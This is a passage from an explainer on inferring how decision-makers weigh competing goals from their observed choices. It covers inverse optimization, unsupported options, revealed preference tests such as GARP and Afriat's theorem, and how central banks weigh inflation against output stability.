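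Watching the farmer pick Q from the same four plans every year wouldn't narrow the range of weights, because each repeat gives the same three inequalities. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that repeated observations of a single decision can't shrink the set of consistent weights. Repetition does help identify the decision when the observer sees it imprecisely, as with people's reports of what they eat. The paper's method fits one decision to the average of all the reports, with an expected error of at most 2σ/√K, where K is the number of reports and σ measures the size of the noise, so four times as many reports halve this limit. With enough reports the observer knows the decision very precisely, but the range of weights is still as wide as that decision allows.

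Researchers who need a single answer often take a central point of the range or the point closest to a prior guess. The midpoint of the farmer's range is 0.53. But an observer could also describe her weights as a ratio of harvest to wildlife, which runs from 0.67 to 2. The midpoint of that range is 1.33, which corresponds to a weight of 0.57. Her choice doesn't support either number better than it supports 0.41, so it's more honest to report the range.

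### The geometry

On a graph with harvest on the horizontal axis and wildlife on the vertical axis, the points with the same weighted total as Q form a line through Q, as in the tangency rule. The line's slope is −w/(1 − w), and the weights are consistent with the choice if no available plan lies above the line.

At a slope of −2/3, the line also passes through R, and w is 0.40. If we tilt the line more steeply while keeping it on Q, R drops below it. At a slope of −2, the line passes through P and w is 0.67, and at any steeper slope P is above the line. With three values, the line becomes a plane, and the consistent weights correspond to all the ways it can tilt while touching the chosen option and leaving no option above it.

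How much an observer learns therefore depends on the shape of the frontier at the chosen point. Where the frontier is smooth, the line can touch it at only one slope, so the choice gives a single ratio of weights. At a kink, or at an item on a short menu such as Q, the line can touch it at a range of slopes, so the choice gives a range of ratios.

Choosing an end point bounds w on one side only. P has the highest harvest of the four plans, so choosing it shows that w is at least 0.67, but there was no plan with more harvest to set an upper limit. The limit of 1 in the table comes from assuming that she doesn't dislike wildlife. A farmer who considered wildlife a pest would also have chosen P. The choice of Q shows that she values both harvest and wildlife without the observer having to assume it, because the inequalities for Q hold only if both weights are positive.

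By contrast, a choice partway along a flat stretch of the frontier fits only one weight. Suppose the farmer can split her land between two plans, and the scores average in proportion. She can then reach any point on the straight edge from R to Q, including (55, 60) from an even split. If she picks (55, 60), her weight on harvest must be exactly 0.40, because at any other weight either Q or R would have a higher total. Every other mix of Q and R gives the same answer. The observer couldn't have predicted her choice from the weight, though, since with a weight of 0.40 she might end up anywhere from 40 to 70 on harvest.

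An agent is unlikely to choose an option in the middle of a flat edge, though. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the option set is bounded and has straight edges, and the weights come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the agent has a single best option, and it is a corner. The farmer would choose an option in the middle of the edge only if her weight were exactly 0.40. If she chooses (55, 60), an observer should question whether her returns are constant along the edge, because with diminishing returns a mix can be the best option for a range of weights.

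### Options that no weights select

Now add a fifth plan, T (50, 60), and suppose that she can't split her land. No other plan beats T on both values, since Q has less wildlife and R has less of a harvest, so T is on the frontier. Yet no weights make it the best choice:

- To prefer T to Q, she must accept 20 points less harvest for 10 points more wildlife. This requires 10(1 − w) ≥ 20w, so w is at most 0.33.
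- To prefer T to R, she must accept 10 points less wildlife for 10 points more harvest. This requires 10w ≥ 10(1 − w), so w is at least 0.50.

No number is both at most 0.33 and at least 0.50.

The graph shows why. The straight line from R to Q passes just above T at (50, 63.3), a point with the same harvest as T and more wildlife. That point is one third Q and two thirds R, so its total is a weighted average of their totals. Therefore, whatever the weights, at least one of Q and R must have a higher total than T, even though neither beats T on both values.

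An option is *supported* if it is best for at least one set of weights and *unsupported* otherwise, as T is. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) divides supported options into corners, such as Q, and points on a straight edge between corners, such as (55, 60) when she can split her land.

Unsupported options are common when choices are discrete. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) reports that the number of unsupported options may grow exponentially with problem size in combinatorial problems, where the agent picks some items from a list or a route through a network. Unsupported options also occur in engineering. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, examined designs for structures that trade off goals such as low weight and stiffness.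 They found that the frontiers were made of pieces, each from a different family of designs. The pieces can leave dents or gaps where they meet, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects the designs in the dents.

The problem disappears if the option set is *convex*, meaning that every mix of two available outcomes is also available. Every option on the frontier of a convex set is best for some set of non-negative weights, a theorem that De Weer and colleagues state in a slightly more general form. In the proof, the outcomes better than the chosen one form a region above and to the right of it. Neither this region nor the option set has any dents, and they don't overlap, so a straight line fits between them. The slope of that line gives the weights. T has no such line because the option set has a dent there. If the farmer could split her land, the dent would fill in and T would drop off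 the frontier, since (55, 60) would be available, with more harvest and just as much wildlife.

This theorem implies that on a convex option set, an observer can find weights that fit any choice on the frontier, whether or not the agent was weighing anything. Fitting one such choice is therefore no evidence that the weighted-sum model is right. If the option set is not convex, the frontier may include options that no weights fit, and an agent choosing one of them would be evidence against the model.

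If the farmer does choose T, the observer can conclude that she was not picking the plan with the highest weighted sum of these scores from these five, but not that she was careless or didn't know what she wanted. At least four explanations are possible.

She may not have been able to choose from all five plans. If Q needed a water licence that she couldn't get, T would be the best remaining plan for weights on harvest between 0.50 and 0.56. R is much less likely to have been the unavailable plan, because T would then fit only a weight of exactly 0.33, where it ties with Q and S.

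Her returns may diminish faster than the scores suggest. If each weight multiplies −1/x instead of x, as in the last row of the foundation's table, T is the best of the five options when the weight on harvest is between 0.32 and 0.37. So an option that is unsupported on one scale may be supported on another, and the observer should check the value functions before concluding that no weights fit the choice.

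She may have been using a rule other than a weighted sum. If she needed a harvest of at least 50 to repay a loan and wanted as much wildlife as possible after that, she should have picked T. De Weer and colleagues give a theorem that rules of this kind, with a limit on every value but one, can reach any option on the frontier. Such a rule could therefore explain any choice on the frontier, so an observer would want independent evidence of the loan.

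Or she may have made a small mistake. At a weight of 0.40, T scores 56 while Q and R each score 58, and she could easily miss a two-point difference if she estimated the harvest only roughly.

### Inverse optimization

The farmer's menu is short enough to work through by hand. When an agent has thousands of options, or a continuous range of them, researchers use *inverse optimization*. This method takes a decision and the constraints on it, and finds the objectives that would have made that decision the best one. It is called inverse because ordinary optimization starts from an objective and finds the best decision.

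Suppose that instead of a fixed menu, the farmer can choose any combination of harvest and wildlife that her labour and water allow. Each point of harvest takes 2 hours of labour and 2 units of water, and each point of wildlife takes 3 hours and 1 unit. She has 290 hours and 190 units, so with x1 for harvest and x2 for wildlife, her limits are

2·x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 290 and 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 190

She again chooses (70, 50), which uses up both.

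The observer begins by writing down the conditions that any best choice must meet. Let a be what one more hour of labour would be worth to her, and b what one more unit of water would be worth, both zero or more. At the best point, the weight on each value equals the worth of the resources that one more point of it would use:

w1 = 2a + 2b

w2 = 3a + b

If w1 were larger than 2a + 2b, she could have done better by moving resources into harvest. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They also require any leftover resource to have a marginal value of zero, but that doesn't apply here because she has used up both resources.

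The observer knows the decision and treats w1, w2, a and b as unknowns. Setting them all to zero is always a solution, because an agent who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one option over another. To exclude this solution, the observer requires the weights to add up to 1, so 5a + 3b = 1.

If only extra labour is worth anything, then b = 0 and a = 0.2, which gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60. If only extra water is worth anything, then a = 0 and b = 0.33, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Mixtures of the two cases give all the weights in between. This is the same range as before, because the labour limit passes through R and Q, and the water limit passes through Q and P.

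Some problems have too many options to write down every comparison. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) describes a way to avoid this when inferring power stations' costs from a schedule of how much each one generated. The observer starts with a plausible range of costs, guesses a value in it, and computes the best schedule under that guess. The guess fits if the observed schedule is just as good under it. If not, comparing the two schedules rules out part of the range, and the observer guesses again from what is left.

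On the farmer's original menu, a first guess of 0.80 for harvest would make P the best plan, and comparing P with Q would rule out harvest weights above 0.67. A second guess of 0.30 would make R the best, and comparing R with Q would rule out weights below 0.40. A third guess of 0.50 would make Q the best, and the search would stop without comparing Q with S. If the first guess had been 0.50, the search would have ended immediately without finding any bounds. The method quickly finds some weights that fit, but an observer who wants the whole range has to keep searching after the first fit.

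### When nothing fits exactly

Because people's choices and observers' measurements are both approximate, often no weights satisfy the conditions exactly. The usual response is to look for the weights that come closest according to some measure of misfit. Different measures can give different weights.

One way to measure how well a weight fits the farmer's choice of T is by how far T's total falls short of the best total available at that weight. The gap is smallest at a weight of 0.40, where it is 2 points, so this measure gives exactly 0.40. Another measure is the distance on the graph between T and the nearest plan that some weights would select. That plan is R, about 14 points away, compared with 22 for Q, so this measure gives the range of weights for R, which is 0.25 to 0.40. An observer should say which measure they are using, because the first reflects how much the farmer lost by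 her own standards and the second how different her choice looked from R.

Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, developed a method of this kind for radiotherapy. A treatment plan must deliver a high dose of radiation to the tumour and as little as possible to the organs around it. Planning software balances these goals with a weighted sum, and planners typically adjust its settings by trial and error until the plan looks right. Chan and colleagues instead inferred the weights from prostate cancer treatments. Their method found weights that made a treatment optimal if it was efficient, and nearly optimal if it was not. The inferred weights produced clinically acceptable treatments with only a few objectives.

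This is good evidence that inferred weights can help with new decisions that resemble the old ones. It is weaker evidence of what the doctors valued, because any weights in the consistent range would have reproduced the same plan, and some may have ranked the organs differently.

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the agent's values are. Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, use the same optimality conditions to look for the objectives themselves. They take the decisions and their weights as given, and write each objective as a sum of simple functions, such as x and x², with unknown coefficients. The conditions then become linear equations in those coefficients. To exclude the all-zero answer, they fix the length of the coefficient vector at 1, then use the singular value decomposition to find the coefficients with the smallest misfit. Even objectives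 that fit perfectly may also make many other decisions optimal, including ones that the agent would never take.

### When more observations don't settle the weights

A single choice can leave a range of possible weights. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, work out when observing many people choose from the same options can narrow that range. In their set-up, people share the same objectives but weight them differently, and the observer sees their decisions but not their weights. Some parameters of the objectives or constraints are also unknown.

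They call a decision problem *identifiable* if no other parameter setting produces a frontier that contains the entire true frontier. If another setting did, every decision that people could make in the true problem would also be efficient under that setting, so no number of observations could rule it out.

They give an example that fails this test, in which two different pairs of objectives have the same frontier. A person who puts a weight of 0.45 on the first objective in one pair makes the same decision as a person who puts 0.54 on the first objective in the other. An observer who doesn't know which pair is right can't tell whether the first objective has more than half the weight, however many decisions they see. Learning some of the unknown parameters or some of the people's weights from another source may resolve this.

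Even when the problem is identifiable, recovering each person's weights requires a further condition, which Dong and Zeng call *bijectivity*. Each set of weights must lead to a single decision, and different weights must lead to different decisions. The farmer's menu fails the second requirement because weights of 0.45 and 0.60 on harvest both lead to Q. A smooth frontier meets it much better. If both conditions hold, the objectives are sufficiently curved, and the data contain no noise, the estimated weights converge on the true ones as observations accumulate.

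Dong and Zeng also show what can go wrong when an observer treats different people as one person. Suppose two groups want less noise and less dust, both measured relative to today's levels. Their options form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2), where the first number is noise and the second is dust. The frontier consists of the two edges that meet at (0, 0). The first group chooses points on the edge from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 1.2), in the half farther from (0, 0). They accept six units of dust for each unit of noise removed, so they weight noise six times as heavily as dust. The second group chooses points on the outer half of the other edge and weights dust six times as heavily as noise.

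An observer who assumes that everyone has the same weights will treat the differences between people as random error and look for the single decision closest to all of them. This is the average, (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle, where a point is optimal only if all the weights are zero. If the observer requires a decision at the edge of the triangle, the closest is (0.5, 0.5), on the far side from (0, 0). The only weights that fit it, up to scale, are −1 for avoiding noise and −1 for avoiding dust. The observer therefore concludes that people want as much noise and dust as they can get, although every one of them wanted less.

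Averaging suits Ahmadi and colleagues' data, where all the reports are imprecise observations of one decision, but it fails here because the differences between people are real. Dong and Zeng instead let the weights vary from person to person. They list many possible weightings, find the best decision under each, and match every observed decision to the closest of these, which gives an estimate of how weights are spread across the population. A plot of the data would also have shown some sign of the problem here, because the decisions fall into two separate clusters and nobody chose anything close to the average.

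## Narrowing the weights with choices from different option sets

The farmer's choice of Q put her harvest weight between 0.40 and 0.67, and offering her the same four plans again wouldn't narrow that range. To tell a weight of 0.45 from one of 0.60, an observer needs a set of plans for which those two weights lead to different choices, which requires a different trade-off rate.

### Designing the next menu

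Suppose the observer offers her two plans, (60, 40) and (50, 50). The first gives her 10 more points of harvest and 10 fewer of wildlife, so she prefers it if 10w is at least 10(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.50. Whichever plan she chooses, the observer can rule out the values of w on the other side of 0.50. If the second plan is (50, 55) instead, the first gives her 15 fewer points of wildlife for the same 10 extra points of harvest, and she prefers it only if w is at least 0.60.

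In general, if a plan gains g of the first value and loses d of the second, she prefers it when g·w ≥ d·(1 − w), which rearranges to

w ≥ d/(g + d)

An observer who wants to test a particular threshold t can pick any g and set d = g·t/(1 − t). The most useful threshold is usually near the middle of the current range, because either answer then removes about half of it. This is *bisection*. If her weight is really 0.57, three choices might go like this:

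| Plans offered | Threshold | She picks | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 40) or (50, 50) | 0.50 | (60, 40) | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| (60, 40) or (50, 55) | 0.60 | (50, 55) | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| (59, 40) or (50, 51) | 0.55 | (59, 40) | 0.55 to 0.60 |

If each choice halved the range exactly, five choices would shrink the original range to less than 0.01. A menu of four well-spaced plans has three thresholds, so one choice from it can narrow the range as much as two halvings, though she may find four plans harder to compare. With three values, the observer needs two ratios of weights and can find each one using plans that differ on only two values.

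Bisection never returns to a half of the range it has ruled out, which is a serious weakness. If she answers one question wrongly, the observer rules out the half that contains her weight, and every later question is about the wrong half.

It also relies on constant returns. The formula uses only the differences between plans, so she should choose between (60, 40) and (50, 50) the same way she chooses between (20, 80) and (10, 90). If she takes the extra harvest in the second pair but not in the first, she probably cares less about each further point of harvest once she has plenty, and a single number can't describe her trade-offs in both pairs.

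### Letting prices set the menu

Observers can rarely choose an agent's option sets, but a shopper's options change whenever prices do. Economists have built a general theory of what her purchases reveal about her preferences. Her budget line is a frontier, and the price ratio is the trade-off rate along it.

Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938. He started from what people buy instead of from assumptions about what they want, hoping to free the study of consumers "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Isaac's lecture notes).

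If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she likes the first more, since she could have bought the second and something extra.

A school buys weekly hours of music and sport teaching. In the first year, each weekly hour of music costs $1,000 and each weekly hour of sport costs $2,000. The school buys one hour of music and two of sport, written (1, 2), for $5,000. It could have bought (2, 1) for $4,000, so it must prefer (1, 2). In the second year the two prices swap, and the school buys (2, 1) for $5,000. It could have bought (1, 2) for $4,000, so now it must prefer (2, 1).

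Because the school bought more of whichever subject had become more expensive, no weights can explain both purchases. Neither can diminishing returns or any other rule under which more music and more sport are both better.

Samuelson's *weak axiom* forbids contradictions between two purchases. An agent can satisfy it and still have circular preferences over three or more options, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, show that the weak axiom is consistent with an agent who uses a separate "local" utility function for each pair of options. An observer who wants a single set of weights therefore has to check longer chains of choices too. The usual test is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, which Hal Varian introduced in 1982. It allows ties but forbids any cycle of preferences in which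 at least one is strict.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a common measure of how large a violation is, the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, the observer counts an alternative as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what the agent spent, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Each year the school spent 5 when the bundle it chose in the other year, and so apparently preferred, cost 4. Its index is therefore 0.8, which means that in effect it wasted up to a fifth of its budget.

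### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function will satisfy GARP. The surprising part is the converse, which Sydney Afriat proved in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964). If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that explains all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the theorem in its modern form. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when the observer can find numbers u and λ, with every λ positive, such that for every pair of occasions s and t

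u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t·(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

The terms mean the following:

- x_t is the bundle the agent bought on occasion t, and p_t is the list of prices at the time.
- p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t is how much more the bundle from occasion s would have cost on occasion t.
- λ_t is how much utility one more unit of money would have brought on occasion t.
- u_s and u_t are the utilities of the two bundles.

So one bundle can be better than another by at most the utility of the extra money needed to buy it. If it would have been cheaper, the bracket is negative and the bundle must be worse.

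For the school, each year's alternative was cheaper by 1. The first year therefore requires u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1, and the second requires u_1 ≤ u_2 − λ_2. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ_1 − λ_2, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

A second school faces the same prices but buys less of whichever subject is more expensive. It buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 4 each time. Each bundle would have cost 5 in the other year, so the conditions are u_2 ≤ u_1 + λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 + λ_2. Both hold if we set both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1. They still hold if we raise either utility to 0.5, so we can't tell from the purchases which bundle the school prefers.

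Once the observer has numbers that work, they can use them to build a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t·(p_t·x − p_t·x_t) across all occasions t. With m hours of music and s hours of sport, this is the smaller of m + 2s − 4 and 2m + s − 4. That function explains both purchases perfectly, but it doesn't give the school a single weight on music, because an extra hour of music adds 1 or 2 depending on which expression is smaller.

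The theorem therefore guarantees only that some continuous, increasing and concave function fits the purchases, not that the purchases determine the weights. (Concave means, roughly, that mixtures are at least as good as extremes.) Many other functions usually fit the same purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the function is also only ordinal, so any transformation that keeps the order of the bundles fits equally well.

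The concavity isn't evidence about the agent's preferences either. Someone shopping on a straight budget line never needs to choose a bundle where her preferences are non-convex, so if any increasing function fits her purchases, a concave one does too. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that concavity becomes testable only when budgets are not straight lines.

### From a utility function to weights

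To get weights, the observer has to assume a form for the utility function. The second school's purchases give very different weights under the four forms in the foundation's table:

| What each weight multiplies | Weight on music, from year 1 | Weight on music, from year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| √x | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| log x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1/x | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The observer couldn't tell the four forms apart from one year of accounts, but with two years at different prices, only the logarithm gives the same weight in both years. Changing the option set therefore tested the form and measured the weight at the same time. The observer considered only four forms, though, and others not in the table would also fit.

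An observer can bound the weights without choosing a functional form by assuming only that the school adds up a separate value for each subject and that returns don't increase. In the first year, the school bought 2 hours of music and 1 of sport when it could have had 1 hour of music and 1.5 of sport for the same money. So its second hour of music is worth at least as much as an extra half-hour of sport, and therefore at least half as much as a full second hour of sport. The second year gives the same result with the subjects swapped. Measured over one to two hours of each subject, the weight on music is between 0.33 and 0.67.

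A choice from another menu narrows the range for the weight. Suppose both subjects cost 1 and the school has 3 to spend. GARP already limits it to between one and two hours of music, since more would contradict its first purchase and less would contradict its second. Crawford and De Rock describe this kind of forecast, which needs no weights. Suppose the school then buys 1.5 hours of each. It could have had (2, 1) for the same money, so going from 1.5 to 2 hours of music is worth no more to it than going from 1 to 1.5 hours of sport. Together with the matching comparison for sport and the earlier comparisons, this puts the weight between 0.40 and 0.60.

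Varian worked out such bounds for preferences in general. For any bundle, bought or not, the purchases imply that some bundles must be better and others must be worse. The *indifference curve* through that bundle, which joins all the bundles the agent likes exactly as much, must run between these two groups. Crawford and De Rock show that the gap between the groups can be very wide after one purchase, and that further purchases at new prices can close it.

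The observer can also check whether any sum of separate values fits the purchases, assuming only that returns don't increase. Crawford and De Rock note that this test needs only linear inequalities. These are Afriat's inequalities written separately for each value, with all the values sharing one λ on each occasion because they draw on the same budget. An agent that satisfies GARP but fails the test is consistent but doesn't have the kind of weights the observer is looking for. For example, how much it cares about music may depend on how much sport it already has.

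### What unlimited data would settle

The bounds keep shrinking as purchases accumulate at new prices. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, studied when purchases determine preferences. According to Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, his follow-up a year later showed that as an observer sees more purchases at a sufficiently rich variety of prices, every preference that fits the data gets closer and closer to the agent's real one. This requires that the amounts bought don't change too abruptly with income and that a further condition holds at the boundary.

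Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for choices between pairs of options, which is closer to the farmer's case. The options offered must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter must eventually ask about every pair of offered options. The result still holds if the person makes random mistakes, provided she picks the option she prefers more often than not and the experimenter uses a suitable random method to draw the options.

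Even so, unlimited data are not enough without some assumption about the agent. In one of their examples, a person always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter never offers exactly 0. After any finite number of questions, some preference fits every answer but ranks 0 equal to 1, with a steep drop between 0 and the smallest number offered so far. The experimenter has to rule out such preferences in advance, for example by assuming that more is better, because no finite number of questions can exclude them all.

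If the agent does add up separate values, an observer who knew all its preferences could work out its weights. The agent's trade-off rate at any point is w1·v1′(x1) divided by w2·v2′(x2), where v1′ and v2′ are the slopes of the value functions. The observer can trace the shape of v1 by holding x2 fixed and varying x1, and the shape of v2 by doing the reverse. Comparing how much each value adds over its stated range then gives the weights. For such an agent, the obstacle to finding the weights is a shortage of varied option sets.

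### Budgets that never cross

We can learn very little from even a thousand purchases if the budgets are badly placed. Suppose a school has 3 to spend when music and sport each cost 1, and 8 to spend the next year, when music costs 1 and sport costs 2. Everything it could afford in the first year is also affordable in the second, with money left over. If it spends its whole budget each year, its second-year bundle always counts as preferred to its first-year bundle, and no first-year choice can contradict that.

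So any pattern of spending is consistent with stable preferences, even if the school buys only music and then only sport, or the reverse. An observer therefore can't distinguish a school with stable preferences from one that reversed its priorities over the summer. If the budget grows but prices stay the same, the trade-off rate doesn't change either, so in a weighted sum each purchase tests the same threshold again. With diminishing returns, such purchases show how the mix changes as the school gets richer, which helps a little in inferring the shape of the value functions.

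This is a practical problem, because incomes often grow faster than relative prices change. In *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, Richard Blundell (2005) argues that newer methods overcome it, providing a powerful test of rationality and tight bounds on how demand responds to prices. One method estimates how spending on each good changes with income, so the observer can estimate what a household would have bought with a budget that does cross the others. Crawford and De Rock report that this tightens the bounds dramatically. However, the method relies on estimated purchases as well as observed ones.

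A contradiction is possible only if the budget lines cross, but even then the test can be easy to pass. With the two schools' prices, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and 5 to spend each time, a contradiction requires both purchases to fall on the part of their budget line that was affordable in the other year. That part is a third of each line, so a school that picked points at random along the lines would contradict itself only one time in nine. According to Crawford and De Rock, comparing an agent with a random chooser is the most popular way to judge such tests, and by that standard passing on two purchases is very weak evidence of anything.

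Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, simulated 500 shoppers choosing among four goods. Each shopper's purchases came from a weighted sum of logarithms plus a distortion that no utility function could produce, and prices varied more than they normally do in real data. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of purchases that would let a test detect the distortion 90 percent of the time.

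For small distortions, the general test of utility maximisation and a test of weak separability both needed large samples. Weak separability assumes that a shopper's preferences within one group of goods don't depend on what she buys outside it. Modest samples were enough to test expected utility, a standard model of choice under risk, and homotheticity, under which the mix of goods depends only on prices, not on the size of the budget. All four forms in the foundation's table are homothetic, so an observer who wrongly assumes one of them may discover the mistake fairly soon.

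### Do the weights stay the same from menu to menu?

Combining choices from different option sets makes sense only if the agent used the same weights for all of them. There are good reasons to doubt that people do. Baron's shoppers, for example, valued travel time more when buying something more expensive.

Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, found a related pattern in experiments where one person divides money with another and the cost of giving varies. Violations of GARP depended systematically on the prices, and moving the prices away from the extremes eliminated them for most participants. They call this price insensitivity. It could badly mislead an observer. Suppose someone has 10 to divide and always gives the other person 3, whatever giving costs. If each weight multiplies the logarithm of what a person receives, her weight on the other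 person looks like 0.3 when each unit given costs her 1, and 0.6 when it costs her 2. She would seem to become more generous as giving got more expensive, when she is only ignoring the price.

The other options on a menu can also affect which one people choose. Psychologists call these influences *context effects*. In the well-known decoy effect, adding an option that resembles an existing one but is clearly worse makes people more likely to choose the existing one. If the farmer picks (50, 50) over (60, 40), her harvest weight is at most 0.50. If the menu also includes (58, 38), which is worse than (60, 40) on both values, she may switch to (60, 40), which requires a weight of at least 0.50. An observer who combined the two choices would conclude that her weight is exactly 0.50, but that apparent precision comes entirely from her inconsistency.

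A shift can also go unnoticed. Suppose her weight is 0.45 when she compares two plans and 0.65 when she chooses from a long list. Her choices between pairs might give a range of 0.40 to 0.55, and her choices from lists a range of 0.50 to 0.70. The ranges overlap from 0.50 to 0.55, so nothing seems wrong, but neither of her actual weights is in the overlap. A narrow range is therefore poor evidence that the weights are stable.

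An observer who can set the menus can check for a shift in the weights in several ways. The simplest is to repeat an early question at the end, since a different answer shows that something changed. The observer can also estimate the range of weights separately for each kind of menu, such as pairs and long lists, before combining the estimates. If the ranges don't overlap, a single set of weights can't explain the choices. Mixing up the order of the menus also helps, since otherwise a change over time will look like an effect of the menu.

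During bisection, a run of answers that all point the same way can be a sign that the weight has changed. Suppose the farmer rejects the extra harvest at a threshold of 0.50 and her weight then rises to 0.62. Every later question is about weights between 0.40 and 0.50, so she takes the extra harvest each time and the range closes in on 0.50 from below. If her weight were stable and equally likely to be anywhere in the starting range, five answers in a row would point the same way only about one time in 16. After such a run, the observer should offer her a menu with a threshold outside the current range, even though her earlier answers made that seem pointless.

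When the observer can only watch, GARP can help date a change. If an agent's purchases are consistent before some year and consistent after it, but contradictory together, a change in preferences around that year is a natural explanation. If they are all consistent together, changes in prices and income could explain them all. Blundell treats the test as a way to describe changing tastes as well as to check for rationality, and *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference* (Blundell, 2017) lists tobacco among the applications. People may smoke less because cigarettes cost more or because they no longer want them as much, and only the second is a change in weights. But the test can separate the two only if the budgets before and after the change cross.

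## Estimating the available trade-offs from data: central banks and an anti-poverty programme

When a farmer chooses among four plans or a school buys lessons at known prices, an observer can list the rejected options. For many agents those options are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the available trade-offs from data before they look for weights that fit, and any error in the estimates carries over into the weights. Economists have done this for central banks, estimating which combinations of inflation and output a bank could have brought about. They have also done it for PROGRESA, a programme that gave cash to poor households in Mexico, estimating how much each family in a poor village would have gained from a grant.

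### How the same weights can lead to opposite outcomes

A central bank typically wants stable inflation and stable output (the amount the economy produces), but its main tool is a single interest rate. Raising the rate lowers both inflation and output. Some disturbances, such as a surge in consumer spending, push both up, so a rate rise counters both. Others, such as a jump in the price of oil, raise inflation while lowering output. A rate rise then brings inflation down but makes output fall further. Cecchetti and Ehrmann (1999), in *Does Inflation Targeting Increase Output Volatility?*, infer central banks' weights from how the banks respond to disturbances of this second kind, called supply shocks, because these force a bank to choose between stabilising inflation and stabilising output.

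They assume that the bank tries to minimise the expected loss

L = E[α(π − π*)² + (1 − α)(y − y*)²]

Here π is inflation, y is the logarithm of output, and π* and y* are the levels the bank wants. The weight on inflation stability is α, and the weight on output stability is 1 − α. The formula squares each deviation from these levels, so a deviation of two points counts four times as much as a deviation of one.

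The trade-off depends on a second number, γ, the percentage of output the economy loses for each percentage point the bank takes off inflation. γ describes the structure of the economy, not what the bank wants.

Suppose that an oil shock would raise inflation 1 point above target and push output 1 percent below target if the bank did nothing. If the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by b points, inflation ends up 1 − b above target and output ends up 1 + γb below it. The loss is

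α(1 − b)² + (1 − α)(1 + γb)²

At the best b, a little more tightening would reduce the inflation term by exactly as much as it would increase the output term:

α(1 − b) = γ(1 − α)(1 + γb)

Rearranging shows that the output miss divided by the inflation miss is α/(γ(1 − α)). A larger or smaller shock changes both misses in the same proportion, so this ratio holds for every supply shock. Squaring it gives Cecchetti and Ehrmann's result:

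variance of output / variance of inflation = [α/(γ(1 − α))]²

This is the tangency rule again, with γ determining the slope of the frontier. The table compares two banks that both have an α of 0.75, so they give inflation three times as much weight as output.

| | Economy with γ = 1 | Economy with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the oil shock | Tighten, taking 0.50 points off inflation | Loosen slightly, adding 0.07 points to inflation |
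| Inflation above target | 0.50 points | 1.07 points |
| Output below target | 1.50 percent | 0.64 percent |
| Output variance divided by inflation variance | 9 | 0.36 |

The second bank cares as much about inflation as the first, even though it lets inflation miss its target by more than output does. To hold inflation to 0.50 points above target, it would have had to let output fall 3.5 percent below. An observer who looked only at outcomes would wrongly conclude that it cares more about output.

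An observer who knows γ can turn the formula round:

α/(1 − α) = γ × (standard deviation of output / standard deviation of inflation)

### Estimates for 23 countries

Cecchetti and Ehrmann estimated γ separately for 23 countries, mostly from quarterly data for 1984 to 1997. They used vector autoregressions, sets of equations that predict each variable from recent values of all the variables. The variables were industrial production, inflation, a short-term interest rate and, for most countries, an exchange rate.

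Central banks change interest rates in response to the economy, so a fall in output after a rate rise may have other causes. To isolate the effect of policy, the researchers looked at changes in interest rates that the equations didn't predict, and assumed that these changes have no effect on output within the same quarter. They divided the average response of output over 12 quarters by the average response of inflation.

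The estimates of γ vary about a hundredfold, from 0.13 for Belgium to 13.76 for the United Kingdom, excluding an implausible 122.55 for Portugal. This variation changes how the outcomes look. The variance ratios in this table are calculated from the published values of γ and α.

| Country | γ | Output variance divided by inflation variance | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.09 | About 20 | 0.83 |
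| Italy | 4.89 | About 1.3 | 0.85 |
| Denmark | 0.70 | About 4 | 0.59 |
| Switzerland | 5.08 | About 5 | 0.92 |

Japan and Italy had very different outcomes but almost the same weights. Denmark and Switzerland had similar outcomes but quite different weights.

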